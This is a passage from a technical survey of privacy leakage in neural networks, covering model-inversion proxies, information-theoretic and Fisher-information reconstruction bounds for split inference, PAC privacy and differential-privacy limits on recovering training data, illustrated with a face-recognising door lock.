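where g is the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the pixels, and P keeps only the directions in which the generator can move the image. To find those directions, they decompose the generator's matrix J and take perpendicular directions that span the same space as its columns. The score is 1 if the generator can follow the whole gradient. A random direction scores about √(k/d) for k latent numbers and d pixel values, which is about 0.06 for 512 latent numbers and a colour image of 224 by 224.

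Peng and colleagues tested the idea by retraining a face classifier with an added reward for alignment. As its alignment during training rose from 0.175 to 0.339, attack accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.8%, even though test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.8%. At an alignment of 0.406, test accuracy was 91.8% and attack accuracy was down to 69.7%. They think too much alignment made the classifier worse at its task and so left less to recover. Whatever the reason, alignment is an awkward proxy for leakage because it can rise while leakage falls.

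The alignment score also predicted leakage poorly in the wider test. Smith and colleagues averaged 450 alignment scores for each network and used the average as the only input to a regression. The fit was 0.244 on the 16 networks used to fit the regression and 0.085 on the 32 held-out ones. Robust accuracy achieved 0.598 under the same attack and evaluator, so that is the fair comparison, not 0.740. The score might do better with the robust evaluator, because the adversarially trained networks had by far the highest alignment, but Smith and colleagues did not test this.

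The difficulty arises partly because the score describes one run of one attack. Changing the generator, the loss or the starting point changes the gradients and therefore the score. Trap-MID had the lowest alignment of the 13 ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, at 0.011 under the published attack, but leaked 87.3% under an adaptive one. Computing the score also requires most of the components of an attack, including a suitable generator, whereas measuring robust accuracy requires only the network and some labelled photographs.

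### Using robust accuracy as a warning

High robust accuracy suggests that a network will leak, but networks with low robust accuracy can leak too. All eight adversarially trained networks in the wider test leaked at least 70% under the robust evaluator, although the standard evaluator gave some of them much lower scores. Trap-MID and MixUp both had a robust accuracy of zero at ε = 0.0025 on FaceScrub, yet the attack still recovered most of the faces it targeted from each.

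A failed robustness measurement also tends to overestimate leakage, which is the safer error. If AutoAttack misses a way to fool the network, the measured robust accuracy is too high, and so is the predicted leakage, provided the coefficients are positive. A failed model inversion attack, by contrast, makes a network look more private than it is. This difference matters for devices, where rounding can block the gradients that three of AutoAttack's four attacks need.

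The evidence comes almost entirely from large image classifiers that started from publicly trained weights and then learned to recognise 530 or 1,000 celebrities. A small network trained to recognise forty employees is very different, and nobody has shown that the same coefficients would apply to it. Fitting new ones would mean training a dozen or more similar networks and attacking them all, which is the work the proxy was supposed to avoid. Any mistakes in those attacks, or in the evaluator that scored them, would also carry over into the predictions.

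Predicted leakage is also less precise when robust accuracy is measured on fewer photographs. With 1,024 photographs, a robust accuracy of 12% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Multiplied by the linear coefficient of 2.299, that gives a standard error of about 2.3 points in predicted leakage. With 100 photographs, which may be all the lock's owner can spare, the standard error in predicted leakage would be about 7.5 points.

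The proxy would also be a bad target to optimise, because the surest way to improve the score is to make the network easier to fool. AT-AT networks gave a wrong answer for every test photograph when AutoAttack could change each pixel by an eighth of a brightness step. How much this weakens a lock depends on which changes an intruder can get the camera to record, since ordinary networks also fail when the changes are large enough to see. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can reduce leakage without making a network more fragile.

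## Limits on recovering an input from intermediate features

Unlike an attack test or a proxy, a reconstruction bound limits how accurately even a better attack could reconstruct the input. It is a proven minimum reconstruction error that holds for every attack under the stated assumptions.

Most of these bounds concern split inference, also called collaborative inference, in which a device runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. Suppose the door lock doesn't have enough computing power to run its whole network. For each visitor, it computes the first few layers and sends the resulting features to the manufacturer's server, which returns a name. Encrypting the connection doesn't help if the attacker works for the company that runs the server.

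These proofs assume a strong attacker, who has the features z of one picture x and knows the device's layers (the encoder) exactly. The attacker also knows the prior, which is how likely every possible picture is. The attacker is trying to recover x, the picture of last night's visitor, rather than the forty training photographs.

### A minimum error from conditional entropy

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, proved that the attacker's error can't be small while much uncertainty about x remains. Their proof starts from the best possible attack. Many pictures could have produced the same features, especially if the device adds random noise to them. The attack with the smallest average squared error answers with the probability-weighted mean of those pictures, and its error per pixel value is

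ξ = E[ Tr Cov(x|z) ] / d

where d is the number of pixel values, Cov(x|z) is the covariance matrix of the pictures that fit the features, and the trace, Tr, adds up the variances on its diagonal.

The rest of the proof connects this variance to the conditional entropy H(x|z). For continuous quantities, the sum in the definition of entropy becomes an integral, −∫ p log p, and the result can be negative. The logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Three inequalities lead to the bound:

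1. Of all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian (the bell curve) has the largest entropy, so H(x|z) ≤ E[ ½ log( (2πe)^d det Cov(x|z) ) ].
2. The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues and the trace is their sum. A geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary mean, so det Cov(x|z) ≤ ( Tr Cov(x|z) / d )^d.
3. The logarithm is concave, so taking the average before the logarithm never gives a smaller result. Together with the other two steps, this gives H(x|z) ≤ (d/2) log(2πe ξ).

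Solving for ξ gives

ξ ≥ exp( 2H(x|z) / d ) / (2πe)

Suppose each pixel value is Gaussian with a variance of 0.04, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the device adds Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 before sending it. After seeing the noisy value, the attacker is left with a variance of 1 / (1/0.04 + 1/0.01) = 0.008. The conditional entropy is ½ log(2πe × 0.008) ≈ −0.995 nats per pixel value, and putting this into the formula gives 0.008 again. The bound is exact here because the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian and equally large in every direction. When the uncertainty differs between directions, the bound is too low.

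For a real encoder, H(x|z) is very hard to calculate. Xia and colleagues write it as H(x) minus the information that survives the added noise. They estimate that information by sorting the features into clusters and measuring the covariance within each. H(x), the entropy of all the pictures the device might process, is unknown, so they replace it with a constant and report only a "relative" entropy. The formula therefore gives no actual minimum error, but the estimate can still help compare encoders on the same data.

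On CIFAR-10, the relative entropy rose together with the error of a trained attack when Xia and colleagues varied the noise. That isn't a demanding test, since almost any measure that depends on the noise would do the same. It is more impressive that the estimate worked as a training target. On FaceScrub, with two convolutional layers on the device, an undefended network let the attack reach a mean squared error of 0.0011. The best existing defence they tried raised this to 0.0155, and adding the entropy term raised it to 0.0211 without reducing accuracy, which stayed at about 80%. (The undefended network's accuracy was 87%.)

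### The Jacobian and Fisher information

Another family of bounds avoids entropy and asks how strongly each change in the picture shows up in the features. The Jacobian J(x) is a table with one row for each feature and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that feature changes when that pixel value changes. If the device adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every feature, the Fisher information matrix is

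I(x) = J(x)ᵀ J(x) / σ²

Each eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix measures how clearly a small change to the input along one direction stands out from the noise. A direction is a pattern of pixel changes, such as brightening the left half of the picture, and a larger eigenvalue means the change is easier to detect. For an encoder that multiplies a single pixel value by 3 and adds noise of standard deviation 0.1, the Jacobian is J = 3 and the Fisher information is 9/0.01 = 900.

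Under the classical Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased estimate of that pixel, meaning one that is right on average for every possible picture, has an average squared error of at least 1/900. Real attacks are biased, so the bound doesn't apply to them. For example, an attacker might ignore the features and always answer with the average face. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the van Trees inequality, which covers biased attacks by including the prior.

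In one dimension the proof is short. Let p(z,x) be the joint probability density of features and pixel, let x̂ be the attacker's answer, and let q be the derivative of log p(z,x) with respect to x. Integration by parts gives E[(x̂ − x)q] = 1 for any attack, because x̂ depends only on z. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives E[(x̂ − x)²] · E[q²] ≥ 1. Finally, E[q²] is the expected Fisher information plus a term for the prior. For a whole picture, the bound of Maeng and colleagues is

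error per pixel value ≥ d / ( E[Tr I(x)] + Tr S )

S = E[ ∇log π(x) ∇log π(x)ᵀ ]

where π is the prior. S is large in directions where the prior already pins the picture down. For a Gaussian prior it is the inverse of the covariance matrix, so the pixel in the earlier example has S = 1/0.04 = 25 and a Fisher information of 1/0.01 = 100. The bound is 1/125 = 0.008, the same as before.

Maeng and colleagues tested the new bound on artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions. An attack that used the prior had a reconstruction error below the Cramér–Rao limit but not below the new bound.

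### Encoders with little or no noise

As the noise shrinks, the Fisher information grows without limit and the bound of Maeng and colleagues falls to zero. This is correct for an encoder that passes on the whole picture, but far too pessimistic for one that discards part of it. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each with a prior variance of 0.04, and the device sends the first almost exactly (σ = 0.001) and discards the second. The attacker can only guess the second, so the average error is about 0.04/2 = 0.02, while the bound gives 2/(1,000,000 + 50), or about 0.000002.

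Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, fix this by using a matrix form of the same inequality:

error per pixel value ≥ (1/d) Tr[ ( E[I(x)] + S )⁻¹ ]

The older bound adds the information in all directions and then inverts the total, so one well-preserved direction can dominate the result. The new bound inverts before adding, which keeps the directions separate. For the two-pixel picture, it gives the correct value, 0.02.

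The size of the difference is easiest to see without the prior term. If an encoder's expected Fisher information has eigenvalues 100 and 1, the attacker's smallest possible errors along the two directions are 1/100 and 1. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) converts Fisher information into an entropy, which leads to a third value.

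| Bound | How it combines 0.01 and 1 | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|
| Maeng and colleagues | Harmonic mean, 2/(100 + 1) | 0.020 |
| Deng and colleagues | Geometric mean, √(0.01 × 1) | 0.100 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Ordinary mean, (0.01 + 1)/2 | 0.505 |

If the encoder is linear, the best attack has an error of exactly 0.505, so the older bound is too low by a factor of about 25. All three values agree when the eigenvalues are equal.

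With no noise at all, the matrix formula still fails because I(x) is infinite. Hwang and colleagues therefore derived a separate bound for that case. Let G(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x), and let the columns of U be perpendicular directions that span everything the average of G discards. Then

error per pixel value ≥ (1/d) Tr[ (UᵀSU)⁻¹ ]

For the two-pixel picture, U contains just the second pixel, so the bound is again (1/25)/2 = 0.02. The bound can exceed zero only if the encoder discards the same directions in every picture. If it discards the left half of one picture and the right half of the next, the average of G has no empty direction and the bound is zero, even though each picture has lost half its content.

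Hwang and colleagues also extend the bounds to LPIPS, the perceptual measure that compares features from a pretrained network. Write Ψ(x) for those features, J_Ψ for their Jacobian, and P for the projection onto the directions that the encoder discards. Without noise,

E‖Ψ(x̂) − Ψ(x)‖² ≥ ( E‖J_Ψ P‖² )² / E‖t‖²

where t combines the curvature of Ψ with the slope of the log prior, both along the discarded directions. The numerator is large when the encoder discards what LPIPS is sensitive to. An encoder that removed only invisible texture would get little credit, which is how a privacy measure for faces should behave.

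### How the bounds compare with real attacks

Hwang and colleagues tested the bounds using Gaussian noise, MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. For Gaussian data and linear encoders, the best attack has an exact formula, and its error matched the new bound. For the real images, they used two attacks. One searches for an image whose features match the observed ones, with a diffusion model as its prior. The other is an inverse network trained to turn features back into images.

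No attack reconstructed an input with less error than the new bounds allow. With random linear encoders, the squared-error bound was reasonably close to the error attacks achieved, while the older bound was far too low whenever the encoder sent fewer numbers than the image contains. The LPIPS bound was loose and nearly constant across these compressing encoders, so it did little to distinguish them.

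The results are less conclusive for neural networks. The gap between the bound and the attack's result grew for trained encoders and deeper splits, which could mean that the bounds are loose or that the attack was weak. Hwang and colleagues ran only the search attack on these encoders because training an inverse network for each would have taken too long, although the inverse network had been the stronger attack on linear encoders that compress. They also tested only 16 images per encoder, so they could easily have missed an attack that does much better on a few unusual images.

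A squared error is hard to interpret by itself, so they suggest a score called the ratio to ceiling:

RTC = log( bound with no features at all / bound with the features )

RTC is zero if the features add nothing to the prior. Below 0.01, most reconstructions contained little meaningful information, but some MNIST digits were still recognisable at 0.005. If the prior left equal uncertainty in all 784 pixel directions, a score of 0.005 would correspond to sending about four exact numbers, which can carry a good deal of information about a digit.

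Hwang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The features must contain at least the 3.3 bits needed to identify the digit, or the server couldn't classify it. An attacker who knows only that the digit is a 7 can guess the average of all 7s, which looks much like the original. This doesn't work on CIFAR-10, because the average of all cat images doesn't look like any particular cat.

A lock is probably closer to MNIST in this respect, because photographs of employee 17 resemble each other far more than photographs of cats do. An attacker who learns the name from the features and has any photograph of employee 17 can produce a good likeness of last night's visitor, whatever else the encoder removed. No useful encoder can prevent that, but an encoder can still protect the rest of the picture, such as clothing, companions or an injury, and the faces of people who aren't employees.

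### Choosing where to split a network

An owner who splits a network must choose the layer at which to split it. By the data-processing inequality, a deeper split can't give the attacker more information about the input, but it requires more computation on the device. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how hard the features at a given layer are to invert. It combines mutual information, conditional entropy, the entropy of the features and the number of nonzero features. Estimating the mutual information takes a lot of data and computation.

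Three of the same researchers, working with two others, then found a cheaper criterion. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, use the intra-class radius

R_c² = average of ‖z − μ_c‖² over pictures of class c

where μ_c is the average feature vector of the class. In early layers, the features follow the details of each picture. At some point, in many networks, they collapse into tight clusters, one for each class. Tight clusters leave less room for detail, so the upper limit on the entropy of z falls and the lower limit on H(x|z) rises. Liu and colleagues call the layers where this happens the "Golden Partition Zone". They argue that this change of representation is what makes inversion hard, and that depth helps only if it brings the change about.

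One study trained inverse networks at different layers of several image classifiers, using 64-by-64-pixel images (12,288 values). In a six-layer vision transformer, reconstructions remained accurate even from the last layer. That network divides the image into 256 patches and represents each with 128 numbers at every layer. In IR-152, a very deep residual network, the mean squared error stayed below 0.02 up to block 48 and jumped at block 49. According to the study, reconstructions with an error below 0.02 usually look faithful to the original.

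The IR-152 result doesn't separate the effect of representation from that of size, because at that block the number of features falls from 16,384 to 8,192, from more values than the picture contains to fewer. VGG19 provides better evidence on representation, because its error doubled from 0.066 at depth 30 to 0.137 at depth 39 although both layers output 32,768 numbers. Stronger attacks only partly closed the gap between early and late layers. On IR-152, they cut the error from 0.018 to 0.012 at block 40 and from 0.057 to 0.049 at block 50.

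The claim about depth is well supported for these networks, at least against trained inverse networks. The theory behind it is weaker, because a rise in a lower bound on H(x|z) doesn't prove that H(x|z) itself rose. The radius also depends on scale, as HSIC does, so a network could reduce it without losing information. It is safer to treat a sudden drop in R_c² as a suggestion about where to run attacks than as a measurement of leakage.

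The choice of network matters for a small device because VGG19 reached the zone with only 2.5% of its parameters on the device, while the residual networks needed more than 78%. The zone also moved with the data, coming earlier for faces than for objects and later for handwritten characters, so an owner would have to locate it again for each task.

Language models probably lack such a zone too. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) studies devices that run the first layers of a language model and send the activations to a server. It proves that adding a correction to the activations removes no information if the change is one-to-one, since an attacker can undo it. In the paper's experiments with such a defence, the attacker used in training recovered only about 50% of tokens (words or parts of words), but a freshly trained attacker recovered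 more than 85%.

Passing the activations through a narrow layer destroys information, and it reduced recovery of sensitive words by 15 to 35 percentage points. But at the widths Noorbakhsh and colleagues used, the guarantee based on the layer's width does not rule out full recovery. Even if each of 256 numbers held just one bit, they could carry 256 bits per token, and identifying one token among 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

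### Where the assumptions fail

The van Trees bounds require a prior with a smooth density. Collections of real photographs don't have one, so Maeng and colleagues, and later Hwang and colleagues, added Gaussian noise to the pictures before encoding them. In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, this noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value. The bound therefore limits how well an attacker can recover the noisy picture, not the original. An attacker who recovered the original perfectly would still have a mean squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 against the noisy version, so a bound of 0.01 or less is compatible with perfect recovery of the original. The proof does not cover systems that encode pictures without adding this noise.

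The prior is also an estimate. Maeng and colleagues warn that an estimate of S that understates what the attacker knows can make the bound incorrect, not just loose. Hwang and colleagues estimate S with a public diffusion model and check it against a mathematical condition that the true S must satisfy. Their estimate violated the condition much less often than the earlier method's, but still did so sometimes. No check of this kind can account for an attacker's private knowledge. For example, a thief might have the staff directory for the forty employees, which a diffusion model trained on faces in general would not reflect.

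For noise-free encoders, an estimated matrix rarely has eigenvalues of exactly zero, so Hwang and colleagues count a direction as discarded if its eigenvalue is less than 0.0001 times the largest. Attacks beat the bound when the threshold was 0.01, while a threshold of zero gave a bound that always held but was very loose. The value of 0.0001 worked in their tests, but a bound that depends on a threshold chosen this way is no longer proven.

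All these bounds apply to an attack's average error over many pictures. Maeng and colleagues explain that no such bound can hold for a single fixed picture, because an attack that always outputs that picture recovers it perfectly. A good average can therefore hide a few badly exposed people. If the best attack has an error of 0.05 on 99 visitors' pictures and zero on the hundredth, the average is 0.0495. Deng and colleagues also give what they call a worst-case bound, but it concerns the picture on which the best attacker does worst. It guarantees only that some picture is hard to recover, so the hundredth visitor's picture could still be recovered exactly.

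The bounds also cover only a single transmission. If a visitor stands still and the lock sends the same picture 100 times with fresh noise each time, the Fisher information is 100 times as large. In the Gaussian example, the minimum error falls from 0.008 to 1/(25 + 10,000), or about 0.0001.

Estimating entropy for thousands of numbers at once is an unsolved problem, as Deng and colleagues point out. Their measure avoids this estimate but assumes an unbiased attacker. The cluster method of Xia and colleagues needs a covariance matrix for each cluster, and they used three clusters per class. On CIFAR-10, this gave them 30 clusters with about 1,700 training pictures each. An owner with forty employees and 100 photographs would have 120 clusters, with less than one photograph per cluster on average.

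### PAC privacy

A minimum average error is also not quite what an owner wants to know. The definition of leakage used earlier was the highest probability with which any attack succeeds. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, bound that probability directly and estimate the risk by simulation. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.)

One definition of privacy uses a game. A data owner draws data X from a known distribution, processes it with a mechanism M, and gives the result to an attacker who knows both the distribution and M. The owner chooses what counts as a success, such as an error below some limit or the right answer to one question. The mechanism is private at level δ if no attacker, however much computing power they have, can succeed with probability 1 − δ or more.

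Let p₀ be the best success rate without seeing the output, and p the best rate after seeing it. Xiao and Devadas prove that

p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) ) ≤ I(X; M(X))

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates. If the attacker starts with a 1% chance and the output carries one nat of information, p can be at most 36%. At 0.1 nats, the limit is about 8%.

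Nobody needs to calculate the mutual information exactly. The owner runs M on many randomly drawn inputs, records the covariance Σ of the outputs, and adds Gaussian noise with covariance B. For a deterministic mechanism,

I(X; M(X) + noise) ≤ ½ log det( Identity + Σ B⁻¹ )

A single feature with variance 1 and noise of variance 1 carries at most ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 nats. The method treats M as a black box and doesn't need a Jacobian, smooth layers or an estimate of S, so it would suit a quantized encoder, whose rounding steps have no useful gradient.

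The guarantee is weaker, though, for a device that has to recognise people. To tell the forty employees apart reliably, the features must carry at least 5.3 bits, or about 3.7 nats. With that much information, the inequality allows an attacker's chance of success to rise from 1% to 88%, or from one in a million to about 31%. Real attackers may succeed far less often, because most of the information may be about the employee's name, but the bound has to cover the case where all of it helps the attacker.

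The covariance formula is exact only when the noisy output is itself Gaussian. Otherwise it overstates the leakage, so the owner adds more noise than necessary. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) aims to overcome this limitation, the "Gaussian barrier". *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) proves that the total leakage from repeated answers is at most the sum of their individual budgets, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answers, provided that the owner adjusts the noise to what the attacker has already learned. A thousand answers at 0.001 nats each would therefore leak at most one nat in total. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies the framework to database queries, where the secret is which of several overlapping subsets of the records produced the answer.

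Hwang and colleagues note that nobody has evaluated the PAC privacy bound for encoders against realistic attacks. Xiao and Devadas caution that pixel distance may not capture what a picture reveals, and recommend asking instead whether an attacker could identify the picture among known candidates. For the lock, the attacker might have to pick out last night's picture from a hundred others of the same employee.

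The simulation also needs plenty of data. The safety margin that Xiao and Devadas require for the estimated covariance grows roughly with √(d/m), where d is here the number of features and m the number of simulated runs. An owner with 100 photographs and 8,192 features has far too little data for the noise calculation to be reliable. The owner could add generated faces, but the guarantee would then hold for visitors who resemble those faces, and not necessarily for the people who use the door.

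## Limits on recovering a training record from the trained model

An attacker who takes the memory chip out of the door lock may want to recover one of the photographs that the manufacturer trained on. The bounds for split inference don't apply here, because the attacker sees the trained network rather than the features of one picture. Ordinary training offers little protection against a well-informed attacker. Balle and colleagues point out that if the training procedure is deterministic, someone who has every other photograph and two candidates for the missing one can train a network on each and see which matches the network on the chip. They also show that for logistic regression and similar simple models, this attacker can calculate the missing record exactly with a formula, without any candidates. The strongest guarantees therefore depend on adding random noise during training.

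### Differential privacy

The formal definition of differential privacy compares two training runs. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible networks,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

E might be the set of networks that accept a certain face. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, swapping one training photograph can make getting such a network at most about 2.7 times as likely. δ is a small allowance for rare failures, often around 0.00001.

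Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) replaces ε and δ with a single budget ρ. It requires, for every α > 1,

D_α( M(D) ‖ M(D′) ) ≤ ρα

D_α(P ‖ Q) = log E_Q[ (P/Q)^α ] / (α − 1)

D_α is the Rényi divergence between the two distributions of trained networks. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and a larger α gives more weight to the outcomes where they differ most. The definition suits Gaussian noise. If swapping a record moves the parameters by a distance of at most Δ, and training ends by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each parameter, then the budget is ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), so halving σ quadruples it. At δ = 0.00001, a budget of ρ = 1 implies an ε of about 8.

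The usual way to add noise when training a neural network is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, DP-SGD shortens any photograph's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the total. Each step uses part of the privacy budget.

The guarantee covers one record, but one person may have several. If the manufacturer has 30 photographs of employee 17, the budget for replacing all of them can be as high as 30² = 900 times the budget for replacing one. To protect the employee, the manufacturer has to treat the 30 photographs as a single record and add enough noise to hide them all.

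### From a privacy budget to a success rate

A value of ε or ρ doesn't directly tell an owner how likely a photograph is to leak. Balle and colleagues' definition of reconstruction robustness makes the connection. Let κ be the best chance of coming within error η of the missing record by guessing from the prior alone. They prove that no attack can succeed with probability greater than

κ · e^ε under ε-differential privacy (δ = 0)

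exp( −(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)² ) under zCDP, if ρ < ln(1/κ)

At ρ = 1, an attacker who starts with a 1% chance of recovering the record can reach at most 27%, while one who starts with a one-in-a-million chance can reach at most 0.06%. The same noise therefore protects a record far better when it is hard to guess.

For whole images, κ can be extremely small. If the attacker knows only that an image of 3,072 numbers lies somewhere in a ball of radius 1, with every point equally likely, and succeeds by coming within 0.5 of it, then κ = 2^−3072, and even a budget of ρ = 100 leaves the attacker a chance of about 10^−567. This helps explain why attacks have failed against models whose ε would normally be considered too large to be useful. However, this prior greatly favors the defender, because under it random static is as likely as a face.

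At the other extreme, the attacker may have narrowed the record to two candidates. Balle and colleagues prove that any training procedure that prevents exact recovery for every such pair must be differentially private.

Later work made the conversion more precise. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, start from tests that decide whether a given record was in the training set. Let f(a) be the smallest share of members that any such test can miss while wrongly flagging at most a share a of non-members. Then

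attack success ≤ 1 − f(κ)

The same formula applies to recovering a record, inferring one attribute and singling a person out. When training adds Gaussian noise once with ρ = 1, an attacker whose chance of success starts at 1% can raise it to at most 18%, instead of 27%.

Kulynych and colleagues applied the formula to the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which has an ε of 10.6. A standard analysis put an attacker's maximum gain over guessing at more than 99 percentage points, and the method of Balle and colleagues put it at 73. The new bound put it at 52 in the worst case, and at less than 0.001 for an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Because the new bound is tighter, Kulynych and colleagues could add about 20% less noise at the same level of risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text-classification task.

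Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, extended the bounds to attacks on several people at once. If a guess about one person would be right with probability p without the model, then under ε-differential privacy it is right with probability at most

e^ε / ( e^ε − 1 + 1/p )

At ε = 5 and p = 1%, this limit is 60%, whereas κ · e^ε would be 148%, which sets no limit. When an attacker targets several people, the probability of recovering at least a given number of records is no higher than if each record leaked independently with this probability. With forty employees, p = 1% and ε = 1, the attacker would recover at most about one record on average, and five or more with a probability of at most 0.4%. The calculation assumes that the records are independent, which two photographs from the same session are not. Swanberg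 and colleagues also have a version for Gaussian noise, which was substantially tighter than the bound of Kulynych and colleagues in their numerical comparison for a single record.

### A transition near the data's effective dimension

These results still require an estimate of κ, which is hard to calculate for realistic images. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, use the entropy of the record instead. Their attacker has all the other records, and the missing record x must be independent of them. Under zCDP, the trained model then carries at most ρ nats of information about x. The same step from entropy to error that gives the bounds for split inference leads to

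E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖² ≥ exp( 2(h − ρ)/d ) / (2πe)

where x̂ is the attacker's answer, d is the number of values in the record, and h is the record's entropy after rescaling it so that the average squared value is 1. The left side is the relative error. It is 1 for an attacker who always answers with zeros, which for centred data means the average picture.

If the values are independent and Gaussian, h = (d/2) ln(2πe) and the bound simplifies to

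relative error ≥ exp(−2ρ/d)

The table shows this calculation for a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and for data that varies in only 50 directions.

| Budget ρ | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Minimum relative error, 3,072 dimensions | Minimum relative error, 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.999 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.994 | 0.670 |
| 100 | 168 | 0.937 | 0.018 |
| 3,072 | 3,448 | 0.135 | below 0.001 |

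A budget of 100 still lets the attacker recover almost nothing when a record has 3,072 independent values, even though an ε of 168 is far above the usual recommendation of at most 10. The same budget gives almost no protection when the record has 50 dimensions.

Real images are closer to the second case than their pixel count suggests. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and faces share a layout, so an attacker who knows a modest number of facts about a photograph can fill in much of the rest. The ρ nats that leak through training therefore have to determine far fewer unknowns.

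Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also show that an attack can succeed once the budget is large enough. They study a linear regression that is fitted exactly and then has Gaussian noise added to its parameters. At the exact fit, the gradients of all the records and of the penalty on large parameters add up to zero. The attacker can calculate every term except the missing record's gradient, which must therefore equal minus the sum of the others. In a linear model, that gradient is the record itself multiplied by a single number, so the attacker can recover the missing picture up to its brightness scale and sign. With the wrong sign, the picture is a photographic negative. The privacy noise adds error to this answer, but for sensible training settings the relative error is at most a constant times d/ρ, which is small when ρ is much larger than d.

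The attack behaved as predicted on real images. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues trained private regressions to distinguish elephants from pandas at several resolutions, and the error curves coincided when plotted against ρ/d. This attack ignored the structure of the images, but a second version, tested on CIFAR-10, kept only the s directions in which the training images vary most. The noise is spread over all 3,072 directions, so discarding most of them removes most of the noise but keeps much of the image. The transition then moved to a budget near s. When s was as small as 10, the error stayed high at any budget because ten directions are too few to describe an image.

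The relevant dimension for the lock is uncertain, because the theorems cover data in a flat subspace and faces probably lie on something more curved. Face generators that work from 512 latent numbers suggest a dimension of a few hundred at most, even for large photographs. The lower bound on error holds for any training procedure, including those for deep networks, but the matching attack covers only linear regression. A budget above the effective dimension therefore doesn't prove that an attacker could recover a photograph from a neural network.

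### A bound that can be computed before training

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, calculate a minimum error for DP-SGD from two separate quantities. The first is the information that training can leak about one record. For a step that uses each record with probability q and adds noise of relative size σ, it is at most

KL( (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²) ‖ N(0, σ²) )

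where N(m, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean m. The two distributions describe the noisy result with and without the record. If every step uses every record, this equals 1/(2σ²) nats, so 100 steps at σ = 10 leak at most half a nat. Neither the size of the network nor its architecture matters, and the manufacturer can do the calculation before training begins.

The second quantity is the entropy of the images, which Bourne and Allison estimate from a sample, allowing enough margin for the result to hold with 95% confidence. They combine the two quantities into a lower bound on the attacker's error using rate-distortion theory, which studies how accurately a limited number of bits can describe something. They then divide this bound by the error of always guessing the average image. A ratio of 1 means the trained model doesn't help the attacker.

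On CelebA with ε = 16, the ratio was at least 0.513 for pixels and at least 0.588 for LPIPS, the perceptual measure. The network's test accuracy was 96.1%, one percentage point below that of a network trained without noise. At ε = 8, the lower bound on the pixel ratio ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 across the four image datasets tested. These are ratios of root-mean-square errors, so 0.513 means that at least 26% of the squared error remains, which might still leave a face recognisable.

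The true error is probably higher than Bourne and Allison's estimate. To avoid estimating the entropy of a whole image at once, they divide a transformed version of it into small blocks. They then assume that everything training leaked could be about each block, which counts the same bits repeatedly. This overcounting accounted for 0.10 to 0.33 of the ratio in their tests. They also assume that the attacker sees the network after every training step, whereas an attacker who has only the trained model sees just the final version.

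Like the bounds for split inference, this bound applies only to the average error, and some individual images in the experiments had errors below it. It also doesn't cover preprocessing that mixes records, such as subtracting the average of all the training photographs from each one.

### When the parameters determine the data

Most networks have no noise guarantee, but that doesn't show that an attacker could recover their training data. In *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of an attacker who sees only the exact sum of several records. The sum has no differential privacy, but the attacker can't work out the individual records from it without prior knowledge. In *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, Wynne (2025) makes the general point that if a model depends on the data only through some summary,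 nobody can recover more than that summary.

For some neural networks, the summary contains a great deal. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, use a theorem about networks with two classes, no skip connections and almost no bias terms. If training continues long enough, the parameters θ approach a direction that satisfies

θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)

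where x_i is a training image, y_i is its class (1 or −1), Φ is the network's output and each weight λ_i is zero or positive. In other words, the finished network is a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training image. The weight is zero except for images on the margin, which are the ones the network classifies least confidently. The attacker knows θ and searches for images and weights that make the two sides equal.

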